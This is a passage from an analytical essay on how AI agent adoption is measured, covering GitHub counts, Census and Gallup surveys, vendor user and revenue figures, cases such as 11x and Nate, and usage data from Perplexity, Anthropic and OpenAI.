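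Better agents make the barrier easier to pass. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains a terminal program, estimates that AI is involved in about 80% of the pull requests he receives. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he says that their fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right within a year. A correct fix submitted to pad a CV is hardly fake, though, because the project wanted it.

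Most published counts include agent-written code that nobody outside the project had to approve. Anyone can create a project and merge an agent's work into it, paying only for the tokens. Such a project could also pass the filters of *Agentic Much?*, because ten stars cost about a dollar and an agent can produce the code and commits. If the researchers drew a new sample, about 1,700 fake projects would raise the paper's 22.20% figure by one percentage point, for roughly $1,700 in stars. The original sample dates from August 2025, so new fake projects can't affect it.

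An agent's maker can shift the figures far more easily by changing a default, as the VS Code episode showed. The most robust version of the measure would therefore count only changes to a fixed list of established projects that someone other than the author merged, and would treat as suspect any jump that follows a change in how agents' work is signed. It would resist paid inflation better than stars, downloads or registrations do, but it would miss a great deal of real use, and more as projects stop accepting outside code.

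Some projects already restrict outside contributions. Treude and Baltes report that the Ladybird browser accepts changes only from its maintainers, and that OpenAI's Codex repository takes no outside code. GitHub now lets any project turn off pull requests, which removes that project from every sample of new pull requests. Chiang (2026) argues in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that such limits reduce the volume of poor submissions but not the risk from trusted accounts, such as the one that published the malicious releases in the xz backdoor.

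### New accounts and contributor counts

Contributor counts treat each account as one person. An agent that works through its operator's account adds nobody to the count, however much it writes. The Copilot agent adds one contributor to a project even if fifty people there use it, while an operator who creates a new account for each of five agents adds five.

A filter for new accounts would not be enough. Neil gives the example of a contributor whose account had been almost inactive from late 2018 until a couple of weeks before its owner began submitting changes. Asking contributors to declare their use of AI would not solve the problem either, since Vanderose found that only 14% of the flagged submissions included a declaration.

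Counting everyone who has opened a pull request is therefore an unreliable way to count people. Counting only those with a merged change should be more reliable, because maintainers reject most poor submissions, but the size of the distortion is still unknown. The ratio of contributors to stars, which Zhang and colleagues prefer to raw stars, has the same problem.

Contributor counts can also fall while a project is thriving. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes projects such as tldraw that refuse outside pull requests and have the maintainers' own agents do the work. There is also no standard ratio for estimating the number of people from the number of pull requests. In Amplifying's recent samples, Devin averaged 10.3 pull requests per author and Claude Code averaged 1.4.

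### How far software's lead carries over

Software developers probably use agents more than people in other fields do, because their work is already text on a computer, automated tests catch many mistakes, and they can undo a bad change in seconds. A lawyer's filing or a nurse's medication order has few of these safeguards.

Part of programming's lead in agent adoption exists only because its agent use is easier to see. Accountants' agents leave no comparable public record, so nobody can search accounting the way *Agentic Much?* searched public repositories. Stein's study of agent tools covers other fields and also found IT far ahead, but it relied heavily on downloads by developers.

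Open-source projects are a poor guide to commercial programming. Many open-source developers pay for their own agents, whereas companies often pay for the agents their staff use, and the researchers expect use in companies to be higher. Public agent work also leans towards AI and machine learning projects, which accounted for 36% of the work Amplifying could classify.

Adoption varies widely even among software companies. Agent files appeared in 2.27% of public projects at the infrastructure firm HashiCorp and 25.80% at Microsoft, which sells Copilot. Because rates differ elevenfold within one industry, their average is a poor guide to adoption in hospitals or law firms.

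## Surveys of firms and workers

Surveys can measure AI use at organizations such as hospitals and law firms, which leave few public traces of it. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses and asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, gives the latest share as 25.0%. Among health care and social assistance businesses, it was 27.6% in early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. These figures cover all kinds of AI, including chatbots, so they don't show how many businesses use agents.

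### A known population

The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes how the bureau draws about 1.2 million businesses a year from its register of American employers, divides them into six panels, and contacts each panel every twelve weeks. The register provides the denominator that npm, GitHub and Moltbook lack. A business that has never downloaded a package or registered an agent can still be selected, and its answer counts as much as an adopter's.

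Scripts can't join the sample of the Census Bureau's business survey, because the bureau picks the firms. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*, each business gets its own 12-character login ID, and a new one for each reporting period. If 20,000 businesses replied, raising the measured adoption rate by one percentage point would take about 200 false answers from selected firms, and doing so again two weeks later would take another 200 from different firms.

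Some kinds of business are more likely to reply than others, so the bureau weights the answers by state, industry and size. Suppose it invites 1,000 small firms and 100 reply, and it invites 100 larger firms and 20 reply. Each small firm's answer then counts for ten firms, and each larger firm's answer counts for five. If 20 of the small firms that replied and 10 of the larger ones use AI, the raw share is 30 out of 120, or 25%. The weighted share is (20 × 10 + 10 × 5) / 1,100, or about 23%.

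A random sample also has an error that statisticians can estimate. For a share p among n replies, the standard error is roughly

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 20,000 replies and a share of 25%, the standard error is 0.31 percentage points, and the 90% margin of error is 1.645 times that, or about half a point. The bureau uses a more elaborate method that accounts for its survey weights. Lichtenberg reports that the latest reading rose 0.4 points, which could be chance by this rough calculation.

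Estimates for small groups have much larger errors. In September 2025 a chart from the investment firm Apollo Global Management appeared to show AI use at big companies falling from about 14% to 12%. Firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of American firms, so a panel of 200,000 includes about 1,800 of them. If one in ten replied, even an average over six panels would have a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The fall was barely larger than that, and the chart had seven lines, which made it more likely that at least one would show a fall by chance. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, put the same group at 40.7% in October 2026, although by then the bureau was asking a broader question.

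### Errors that a large sample does not fix

The survey is voluntary. If firms that use AI were 1.5 times as likely to reply as other firms, a true share of 18% would show up as 25%, and sending out more invitations would not correct the bias. The weights correct for it only as far as state, industry and size explain who replies. The top size class is "20 or more" employees, so it would include both a 25-person workshop and a 25,000-person bank. Still, the questionnaire is mostly about sales, hiring and demand, so it should attract fewer AI enthusiasts than a survey about AI would.

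The sample list described in June 2026 came from the 2023 Business Register, so it excluded companies founded later. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, found higher AI use at younger firms, which suggests that this exclusion makes the Census figure too low. The survey also leaves out government bodies and businesses with no employees. It therefore misses a freelancer who runs ten agents, while a registration count might include the same person ten times.

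### The question that changed

From September 2023 the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services". The share saying yes rose from 3.7% at the start to about 10% by late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The government shutdown stopped collection from 6 October to 16 November. When the survey resumed, the bureau asked instead about "any of its business functions", and Kent Applied puts the first result at 17.3%.

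A dental practice that used AI only to write its adverts could answer no in September and yes in November without changing how it used AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that among EU firms that use AI, 35% use it in marketing and sales and about 21% in production.

A small part of the 7.3-point jump must be real growth during the six-week gap. Under the old question, the share rose from about 7% in the first quarter of 2025 to 10% by October, or roughly 0.4 points a month. Six weeks at that rate adds 0.6 points, so the new wording accounts for more than nine-tenths of the jump. A forecaster who joined the two series would conclude that adoption was doubling about every two months. Under the new question alone, the share rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in 46 weeks, a doubling time of about 21 months.

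Multiplying the old figures by 1.7 would not make the series consistent, because the wording affected some firms more than others. Willison's charts show the figure for large firms rising from about 12% under the old question to about 30% by February.

The new question may still miss a lot of AI use. In Europe, five times as many firms use AI for some purpose as use it in production. Applying that ratio to the early 2025 American figure gives 34%, twice what the bureau found in November. The St. Louis Fed suggests that one reason is that the European survey lists eight specific technologies, while the Census Bureau asks one general question with a few examples. People are less likely to remember a use that the survey doesn't name.

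Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that an unnamed Census economist who worked on the survey opposed the change in question wording because it ended the only series that ran from 2023. Ramp, a financial software company with its own AI adoption index, supported the change. Statistical agencies can limit the damage from such a break by giving the old and new questions to random halves of the sample for a few rounds, which measures the effect of the wording directly.

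The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when the bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. An executive order had told federal agencies to use the new term. The last reading under the old name was 24.6%, so the 25.0% reading probably came from firms asked about SI. If so, the new name made little difference, though an effect of half a point either way would be hard to detect.

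The 28.2% of businesses that expect to use AI within six months include those already using it, so the planned increase is about 3 points. Lichtenberg's phrase "another 28.2%" wrongly suggests that more than half will soon be using AI. In an earlier survey round, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026) found 18% using it and 22% expecting to within six months. Firms have been fairly good at predicting their own use. According to Allen's Federal Reserve note, about 9% planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and adoption matched that by the end of June. The latest reading is 2.3 points above what firms had expected.

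### Share of firms and share of workers

*Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) mentions a review of 16 surveys in which work-related adoption ranged from about 5% to 40%. Differences in firm size can produce a gap that wide even without errors.

In a hypothetical economy of 1,000 firms, ten large firms employ 1,260 people each and 990 small ones employ 10 each. The large firms, which adopt AI first, have 56% of the 22,500 workers, the same share that firms with 250 or more employees have in the United States.

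| Stage | Large firms using AI | Small firms using AI | Share of firms | Share of workers at those firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 0.5% | 28% |
| Middle | 10 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 1% | 56% |
| Late | 10 of 10 | 240 of 990 | 25% | 67% |

Between the middle and late stages, the share of firms using the tools rises 25-fold, while the share of workers using them rises by less than a fifth. The same period could therefore be described as explosive growth or stagnation, depending on which figure is used. If a third of the staff at each adopting firm used the tools, only 22% of workers would be users at the late stage.

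Weighting firms by headcount also raises adoption figures in real surveys, but by less than people often assume. Bonney and colleagues found that it raised the Census figure from 18% to 32%. The Atlanta Fed's 78%, which Allen compared with the Census figure, is also weighted by headcount. Brown attributes the high Atlanta Fed figure to that weighting, but weighting adds only 14 points to the Census figure. The remaining 46-point gap between the two surveys must come from differences in who answered and what they counted as use.

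Survey results probably depend heavily on who fills in the form. In the workers' survey that Allen cites, 35% had used generative AI at work in the previous week. If use were spread evenly, 99% of ten-person firms would have at least one user. Use is concentrated in certain industries, but even if only 3.5% of staff used AI, nearly every firm with 250 employees would have a user. Yet the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms of that size using AI at 37%. Most respondents at large firms must be answering for tools the company has officially adopted, or must not know what their colleagues are doing. The 25% is better read as the share of businesses that consider themselves AI users than as the share in which somebody uses AI.

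### Gallup, McKinsey and the choice of threshold

In a Gallup poll of employees in August 2026, 53% said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% a few times a week or more, and 16% every day. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives the shares a year earlier as 45%, 23% and 10%, based on 23,068 workers. The share reporting any use grew by 18%, and the share reporting daily use by 60%. The daily figure is a closer measure of dependence on the tools, since the yearly one includes anyone who tried a chatbot a few times and then stopped.

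Gallup recruits its panel at random and weights the answers to match the US adult population on traits such as age, education and region. Its results are close to those of the separate survey that Allen cites, in which 41% of workers had used generative AI at work by the end of 2025 and 12% used it daily. Because different organisations drew the two samples, their agreement is good evidence that the worker figures are roughly right, unless workers misreport in the same way to both.

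In August, 49% of employees also told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI. Gallup's page later describes this as 49% of organisations, but by the arithmetic of the table above, those employees could work for a far smaller share of organisations. Gallup added a "don't know" option to this question in 2025, so earlier answers aren't comparable with later ones.

The consultancy McKinsey gets a much higher number. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. The survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, and 36% of respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Of those who use AI in their own jobs, 72% were top executives or senior managers. McKinsey weights responses by each country's share of world GDP, which doesn't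 correct for the excess of large companies and senior staff. At least 552 people had also answered the year before, and people who keep answering a consultancy's AI survey are probably more interested in AI than their peers.

McKinsey also changed its definition in 2025, from counting organisations that had adopted AI in at least one function to counting those that regularly used it in at least one.

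| Who measured | Date | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, reported by Lichtenberg | Late 2026 | Someone at each business | Any business function in two weeks | 25% of businesses |
| Gallup | August 2026 | Employees | A few times a year or more | 53% of employees |
| Gallup | August 2026 | Employees | Every day | 16% of employees |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | May–June 2026 | Mostly senior staff | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% of respondents |
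| Yotzov and colleagues | Published February 2026 | Senior executives in four countries | Firm actively uses AI | 69% of firms |

The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) estimates from payment records, apparently Ramp's, that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. If the data are Ramp's, the estimate covers only its customers, and companies that buy modern expense software are unlikely to be typical. The measure also misses firms whose staff use only free tools.

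The Census figure, read as a low estimate, is the best of these for a policymaker who wants to know how many American businesses use AI. Gallup's is better for estimating how many workers could be affected. McKinsey's is useful mainly for comparing groups within its own sample.

### Asking about agents

The Census and Gallup figures don't separate agents from other AI. The Census question has listed "virtual agents" as an example since 2023, and the current version lists virtual AI agents for customer service. In customer service the term usually means a chatbot that answers callers, and any firm that has one counts toward the 25%.

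McKinsey does ask about agents, which it defines as systems built on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) that "act in the real world" and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves. This is close to defining an agent as a model working in a loop with tools. Because the question uses the words "capable of", a coding agent still counts if its settings make it stop for permission.

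Among organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% of respondents reported scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% in 2025. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed flat at 22%. The overall share was about 29%, but no single function had more than about 12%. The "at least one" measure is easy to meet because it counts scaling in any of eleven functions.

When McKinsey asked about each type of tool separately, 47% were scaling chatbots across the organisation, and about 20% each were scaling coding agents and other agents. Since some firms do both, the share scaling either kind of agent must lie between roughly 20% and 40%, so the 29% is at least consistent with these figures.

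Respondents still have to decide which box a product belongs in. A chatbot that can browse a website and book a table might go in either, especially when vendors sell chatbots under the name of agents. Senior managers may know only what the sales brochure called it. The effect on the result depends on two rates:

reported share = s × t + f × (1 − t)

Here t is the true share of organisations with agents, s is the share of those that report having them, and f is the share of the others that wrongly claim to have them. If 10% really have agents, 80% of those report them, and 15% of the rest mistake something else for an agent, the survey would find 8% + 13.5% = 21.5%, and most of the organisations saying yes would be wrong.

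The true share behind the 22% for smaller organisations depends heavily on f, the false-claim rate. If s is 90%, the true share would be 15% with f at 10%, and about 3% with f at 20%. McKinsey reports neither s nor f. Including chatbots as a separate choice probably keeps f down, but the published answers don't show by how much.

Firms may also fail to report agents they use. A firm whose accounting package uses an agent to chase unpaid invoices may think of it as accounting software and say no. Asking what the software did would help reduce both over-reporting and under-reporting. A survey could ask whether, in the past two weeks, any program had sent a message, changed a record or made a payment after choosing the steps itself, and then ask for the product's name. Researchers could check a sample of the named products and estimate s and f.

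### Survey answers and logged use

Logs from workplace software show much lighter use than the headline survey figures suggest. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) cites a finding by the monitoring company ActivTrak that 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools. In a separate analysis of more than 120,000 workers, 82% of AI users kept using the tools from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% used them consistently in their workflows.

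This doesn't show that workers exaggerate. One per cent of a 40-hour week is 24 minutes, so someone who uses a chatbot for four minutes each workday falls below that threshold and can truthfully claim daily use. In Gallup's data, about 30% of AI users say they use it daily, which is consistent with ActivTrak's result. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives' use averaged 1.5 hours a week, nearly 4% of a 40-hour week, but a few heavy users can raise an average.

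Logs also have definitional problems. Young notes that Microsoft's dashboard counts an employee as an active user of its Copilot assistant after one deliberate action in 28 days, while its stricter "habitual" category requires use in at least nine of the past twelve weeks. A company could report the share of employees in either category as its adoption rate.

Researchers need survey answers and usage logs for the same people to find misreporting. Suppose 1,000 employees agree to have their answers compared with company logs, 530 say they use AI, and the logs show 480 users. If 430 people appear in both groups, then 100 reported use that the logs don't show, and 50 used AI without reporting it. The totals differ by only 50, but 150 answers don't match the logs. The 100 may include people who used AI on a personal phone, which company logs don't cover, as well as people who wanted to look up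 to date.

Anonymous surveys could sometimes measure real use of agents more accurately than logged token counts. The Meta and Amazon employees who set agents pointless tasks would all appear in the logs as heavy users, but they would have no reason to exaggerate their use in an anonymous survey.

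## What AI companies report about users and sales

An AI company can tell how many people use its agent without a survey, because its servers log every task and its accounts show every payment. Outsiders see only the totals the company chooses to publish, and they can't recount them the way He and colleagues recounted GitHub stars.

### Users, seats and pilots

A weekly active user is an account that used a product at least once in seven days. The company decides what counts as use, which could mean finishing a task or merely opening the app. Someone with a work account and a personal account can count twice.

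A paid seat is a licence for one employee. It counts from the day the employer buys it, even if the employee never logs in. A hospital might buy 1,000 seats for an agent that updates records. If 300 staff log in during a month, 120 in a typical week, and only 30 ever let the agent change a record, the supplier still counts 1,000 paid seats.

Published figures often combine full deployments with pilots, which are limited trials, usually with few staff and an end date. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, found that 81% of marketing technology leaders were piloting AI agents or had already implemented them. A company where three people tried an agent for a month counts the same in that figure as one whose agents run every campaign. Among leaders piloting or using agents, 45% said that vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance, so many of the pilots may have gone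 no further.

### How one good month becomes a large annual figure

Contracted revenue is the amount that customers have agreed to pay, including for service that hasn't started. Annualised revenue, or run rate, is usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of current subscriptions, excluding one-off payments.

Suppose a start-up that sells an AI sales agent earns $200,000 a month from subscriptions. In March, 50 more firms begin three-month trials at $2,000 a month each, and a bank pays a one-off $500,000 for installation. An insurer also signs up to pay $1.4 million a year from September, with the right to cancel before then. Ten of the trial firms stay on, and the insurer cancels in August.

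| Figure | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | $800,000 × 12 | $9.6 million |
| Contracted annual revenue | $300,000 × 12 + $1.4 million | $5.0 million |
| Annual recurring revenue | $300,000 × 12 | $3.6 million |
| Revenue in the 12 months from March | $2.4 million + $500,000 + $300,000 + $180,000 | $3.38 million |

The founder could announce any of the first three figures in March without falsifying the company's books. The largest is nearly three times what the company later earns.

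Annualising can also understate revenue. If a company's revenue grows by 10% every month, its revenue over the year starting in March will be about 21 times the March figure, not 12 times. The method works badly when the month is unusual, and a company can choose which month to announce.

### The customers 11x listed

The start-up 11x sells an AI bot that automates sales work. In March 2025, TechCrunch's *a16z- and Benchmark-backed 11x has been claiming customers it doesn’t have* reported that the company was in financial trouble, largely of its own making. TechCrunch spoke to nearly two dozen people, including investors and current and former employees. Some of them thought that Andreessen Horowitz, which led one of 11x's funding rounds, might sue, but the firm denied it.

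According to the version of the article on All Global News, the software company Airtable ran only a short trial of 11x's product in late 2023 and never put it into production, but 11x's website still listed Airtable as a customer on 21 March 2025. Two other listed companies, Pleo and Rho, confirmed that they used 11x's products. 11x said it removed inaccurate references when asked, and blamed "human error" for a limited number of exceptions.

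The reporters checked the list by asking the companies on it. An investor could do the same in an afternoon, so a list of named customers is much easier to check than a total number of users.

A dispute about how many customers stayed is harder to settle. In *AI Company Accused of Fraud?*, OnlyCFO reported both the accusation that 11x had lost 70–80% of its customers and the company's reply that losses were high among early customers but retention was now 79%. The company's 79% is gross revenue retention, the share of revenue from existing customers that a company keeps, excluding new sales.

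A company can lose most of its customers and still keep most of its revenue. If 75 customers paying $1,000 a month leave and 25 paying $12,000 a month stay, the company has lost 75% of its customers but kept 80% of its revenue. Retention rates also depend on the period they cover. Keeping 79% of revenue each year is respectable for a young company, but keeping 79% each quarter would leave only 39% after a year.

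### Nate and the hidden workers

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 and marketed its app as a way to buy from any online shop with a single tap. The app was supposed to choose the size, enter the payment details and confirm the order by itself. Saniger told investors it could "transact online without human intervention".

U.S. prosecutors allege that the shopping app Nate completed effectively none of its purchases by itself. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, an April 2025 indictment alleges that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand. Morris (2025), in *The Justice Department has indicted the former CEO of a shopping app*, adds that some of the workers were in Romania. In autumn 2021, former CEO Saniger allegedly told engineers to build simple bots to help with the holiday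 rush, although he had previously said that Nate didn't use any.

Investors asked about automation before investing. Saniger allegedly assured them that people handled only a few "edge cases". Nate had an internal dashboard showing the real automation rate, but prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to it and told staff the data was a trade secret.

Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each carrying up to 20 years in prison. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed a parallel civil case seeking civil penalties, repayment of gains, and a ban on Saniger serving as a company officer or director. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) puts the money raised at over $42 million, while prosecutors put it at more than $40 million.

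Saniger pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (17 December 2025). A $250,000 bond allows him to live in Spain. The plea appears to be the latest public step in the case, so the allegations remain unproven. Nate ran out of money and sold its assets in early 2023. Its investors lost nearly everything, according to Wizcazea's *Startup's AI was a fraud*, which cites TechCrunch.

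If the allegations are true, people rather than agents placed almost all of Nate's orders. An accurate count of completed orders would therefore have been almost entirely wrong as a count of agent purchases. Shops would have had no reason to object, since their bot detectors would have correctly classed most of the visits as human. The best outside evidence would have been the payroll, because a company whose software places the orders doesn't need hundreds of people to do it.

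### Agent washing

"Agent washing" means selling an ordinary chatbot, assistant or automation tool as an AI agent. In June 2025 Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI were real, according to Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025). Gartner also predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, because of rising costs and unclear business value.

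The figure of 130 is an estimate of how many sellers have real agents, not of how much those agents are used. If there were 3,000 sellers, about 4% would have real agents, but they could include the biggest AI companies and account for nearly all the agents at work. The estimate also describes the market in June 2025. A company that had only a chatbot then can now build its product on a capable agent from one of the large providers.

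The practice continues, though. In May, Gartner (2026) warned that sellers of supply-chain planning software were relabelling conventional automation as agentic, and that any seller promising fully autonomous planning before 2027 was overstating what was possible. Gartner sells advice to buyers of such software, so it benefits when they are wary.

Relabelling a product can make agent adoption appear to jump suddenly. If a company with 2 million chatbot users renames the chatbot an agent, it can immediately report 2 million agent users. Surveys can contain the same error.

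### What Perplexity's records show

Providers also hold the best evidence about real agent use because they can see what each user asked for, what the agent did and whether the user came back. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) uses such records to study Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. Five of the paper's six authors work at Perplexity, which makes Comet.

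The study covers desktop use from 9 July to 22 October 2025, with millions of users and hundreds of millions of queries. A query counted as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as email or a calendar. Web searches didn't count. The researchers also removed the sample tasks that Comet shows to new users, so trying one didn't make someone an adopter.

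Anyone who made at least one agentic query during the period counted as an adopter. That is a low bar, particularly because software controls when the agent starts and sometimes starts it by mistake. If the agent started by mistake in one of every 500 ordinary searches, a person who made 100 such searches would have an 18% chance of being counted as an adopter by accident.

Access opened in stages, starting with subscribers to the most expensive plan and some people from a waiting list. Yang and colleagues found that the average user in this first group made nine times as many agentic queries as the average user in the group that got access on 2 October. But the first group had up to 105 days to use the agent, while the October group had about 20. After adjusting for this, the first group still made more queries, but less than twice as many.

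Personal tasks made up 55% of agentic queries, professional tasks 30% and educational tasks 16%. The study left out enterprise customers, so it can't show how companies use agents. It also left out private browsing and people who had refused to let Perplexity train models on their data.

### What Anthropic's records show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that customers' agents took through Anthropic's API. It also uses data from the company's own Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish.

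In Claude Code, the median turn (the time the agent works before it stops) lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Most percentiles below the 99th barely changed, so the growth came from a small minority of users giving the agent much longer jobs.

Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more often, which no outside counter could have shown. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users had stopped approving each step and were watching for mistakes instead.

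Nearly half of the API tool calls were for software engineering, 73% appeared to have a human involved, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A language model classified the calls, and Anthropic found that it sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the 73% is probably too high.

Anthropic can't reliably group API calls into tasks, so the low share of irreversible actions doesn't show how many tasks include one. If an average task took 50 calls, 0.8% of calls would be enough for 40% of tasks to include one irreversible action. Coding's share of tasks could also be far below half, because one coding job with 200 calls counts as much in the sample as 50 email jobs with four calls each. Some of the calls came from safety tests, which Anthropic can't always tell from real work.

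A later report by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It gives average use as 20 hours a week, but a few heavy users may account for much of that, and the hours may include time when the agent was working without a person's attention.

### What OpenAI's records show

The newest large study, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), found that Codex's weekly active users rose more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. All six authors were OpenAI employees or paid contractors. OpenAI had released Codex apps for Mac and Windows and opened the product to people on its free plan, so some of the growth probably came from wider access.

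Adoption looks very different depending on whether the study counts people or output. The table compares Codex with ChatGPT in June.

| Group | Active users who used Codex in 28 days | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

Codex produces far more text per user than ChatGPT does, which explains most of the gap between the columns, and heavy users widen it. Among engineers in outside organisations, Codex produced 88.3% of all output tokens, but the average engineer got only 26.8% of their tokens from it. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reported the 99.8% figure for OpenAI's own staff. They have no usage limits and their employer makes the product, so the other two rows are a better starting point for a forecast.

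Johnston and colleagues treat Codex as the agent and ChatGPT as the chatbot, which they acknowledge is a simplification. In one week of June, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used an outside tool. If ChatGPT had more than about three times as many turns as Codex, most of the turns that used a tool were in ChatGPT. Some of those ChatGPT turns must have been agentic work that a count of Codex users leaves out, although a single web search doesn't make a chatbot an agent.

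Hours of use also need careful interpretation, because the study adds up the hours of agents that run at the same time. On 11 June the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours in an average day.

The study also used a language model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. Among personal accounts, the share of users who made at least one eight-hour request in a month rose from 2.1% in December to 25.6% in May. Part of that rise could come from people making more requests, since each request is another chance to pass the eight-hour threshold.

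A second figure suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The share of users making at least one request of an hour or longer rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. If the mix of requests had stayed the same and users were alike, the one-hour figures would imply 2.8 times as many requests per user, while the eight-hour figures would imply 14 times as many. Both can't be right, so the requests probably got harder. The sample covered only 0.1% of personal accounts and included only people who let OpenAI train on their data.

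Johnston and colleagues suggest that counts of active users may become less informative as agents spread, and that researchers should also track task difficulty, how long agents run and how many agents a person manages at once. Only the provider can measure most of these, so the better measures would make outsiders more dependent on what it reports.

### Users of rival products

None of these companies can see what its customers do with a competitor's product. Suppose 1,000 developers use agents. In January, 700 use only Claude Code, 200 use only Codex and 100 use both. By June, 300 use only Claude Code, 400 use only Codex and 300 use both. OpenAI would see its users rise from 300 to 700, and Anthropic would see its users fall from 800 to 600. Adding the two companies' figures gives a rise from 1,100 to 1,300, even though the number of developers using agents is still 1,000.

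Comparisons within a single company avoid double counting but miss tasks that people give to other companies' products, such as Claude. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared similar tasks on Perplexity's search product and on Computer, its more autonomous agent. According to Johnston and colleagues, the study found that Computer did substantially more of the work and took less time.

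Stein points out that most studies of this kind use data from American platforms, with little evidence from Chinese ones. A provider's study is good evidence of how people use that product but weak evidence of how many people use agents.

### Revenue as a measure

Revenue is much harder to fake than a user count because someone has to pay for each sale, while a script can create a million accounts for almost no money. A seller can still inflate its revenue by passing its own money through a friendly buyer, as some wallets did with x402 payments, but auditors examine listed companies' accounts, and falsifying them can lead to prison. However, most AI start-ups are not listed, and even listed companies' audits don't normally cover user numbers or annualised revenue.

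Even accurately reported revenue can be a poor guide to use, because it depends on the price per task as well as the number of paying customers and how many tasks each one runs. If a provider cuts its price by three-quarters and its customers run three times as many tasks, revenue falls by a quarter while use triples. Because of discounts, two companies can also run the same agents for the same hours and pay very different amounts.

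Bundling makes it unclear how much revenue comes from each product. Suppose a software company adds an agent to its office suite and raises the monthly price from $30 to $36 per seat for a customer with 10,000 seats. It could credit the agent with the extra $60,000 a month or with the whole $360,000, even if only 500 people ever open it.

Adding up revenue across companies counts some of it twice. If a start-up charges a customer $100 for an agent's work and pays $40 of that to a model provider, their combined sales are $140, though the customer spent only $100.

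Revenue also misses people who don't pay. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* points out that counts of businesses with paid subscriptions leave out much of the AI use at work, because many employees use tools their employer doesn't provide. Revenue figures largely miss open-source agents too. OpenClaw, for example, is free. If it uses a commercial model, the payment appears in the provider's API revenue along with payments for chatbots and everything else. If it uses an open model on the owner's computer, nobody records a sale.

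## Forecasting from figures that may be inflated

Forecasters often try to predict when adoption will reach a milestone, such as a million agents doing real work. That date depends on the current number of agents and how fast it is growing, and inflated figures affect the two estimates differently.

### Levels and growth rates

Let R be a reported count and s the ratio of real use to that count, so that real use is A = s × R. This ratio combines the effects of missed, duplicated and fake units, which are separate terms in the identity R = c × d × A + X. It can be above 1 because some counters miss most real use.

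Over t months, each quantity has a monthly growth rate g = ln(end / start) / t. Because A is a product, the rates add:

g(A) = g(R) + g(s)

A count growing at a continuous rate g doubles every ln 2 / g. If s, the share of the reported count that is real use, stays constant, its growth rate g(s) is zero and the reported count grows as fast as real use, however inflated it is. If s falls, the reported count grows faster than real use.

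Suppose a platform reports 100,000 agents in January and 400,000 in July.

| Series | January | July | Doubling time | Months from July to one million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported count | 100,000 | 400,000 | 3 months | 4 |
| Real agents, if the share stays at 50% | 50,000 | 200,000 | 3 months | 7 |
| Real agents, if the share falls from 50% to 20% | 50,000 | 80,000 | 8.8 months | 32 |

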